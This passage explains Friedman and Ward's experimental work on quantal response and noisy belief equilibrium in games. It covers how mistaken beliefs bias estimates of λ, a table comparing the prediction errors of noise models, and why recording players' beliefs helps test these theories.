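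Friedman and Ward attribute the difference to the roles. The player with lopsided payoffs sees a tempting action, considers that the opponent will see it too, and thinks one step further. To check this, they gave both groups the same choices in games that can be solved by eliminating dominated actions. Former Row players showed more strategic sophistication in these games, and since the roles were assigned at random, experience of the role must have caused it. Asking Row players to state their beliefs had a similar effect. They then took the tempting action less often, while a control group that never stated beliefs did not change. The stated beliefs may therefore differ somewhat from those that guided the first-stage choices.

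Wrong beliefs distort estimates of λ. Suppose that in the running game Row plays Up 60% of the time, but Column expects 90% and follows the logit rule with λ = 1. Column thinks Right is worth 1.6 more than Left and plays Left 17% of the time. An analyst who assumes correct beliefs calculates a payoff difference of only 0.4 and estimates λ = 4 from the same play.

To measure how much each kind of noise matters, Friedman and Ward predicted every student's choice frequencies in two ways. For one prediction, they fixed the student's belief in each game at its median and used a fitted rule for noisy choice. For the other, they let beliefs vary and assumed a best response to each. The table gives the average error of these predictions, where 0 is perfect.

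| | Row players | Column players |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in choices only | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Noise in beliefs only | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Random choice | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Noise in choices alone explains the data about as well as noise in beliefs alone, so a model with noisy choices can fit a game in which much of the noise lies in beliefs. The fitted model can then mispredict play in a different game. Friedman and Ward imagine a matching pennies game in which, given the opponents' play, Up earns 32 on average and Down earns 12, and people choose Up 60% of the time. In a second game, Up always pays 32 and Down always pays 12, whatever the opponent does. A fixed response function again predicts Up 60% of the time, because the expected payoffs are the same. But players in the second game don't have to guess what the opponent will do, so nearly everybody would presumably choose Up.

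Allowing noise in both choices and beliefs would solve this problem, but the theory would rule out fewer outcomes. In Friedman and Ward's games at X = 80, regular QRE and noisy belief equilibrium each allow 15% of all possible outcomes, while a model with both kinds of noise allows 51%. Data on choices alone can rarely contradict such a model, so Friedman and Ward recommend collecting beliefs as well.
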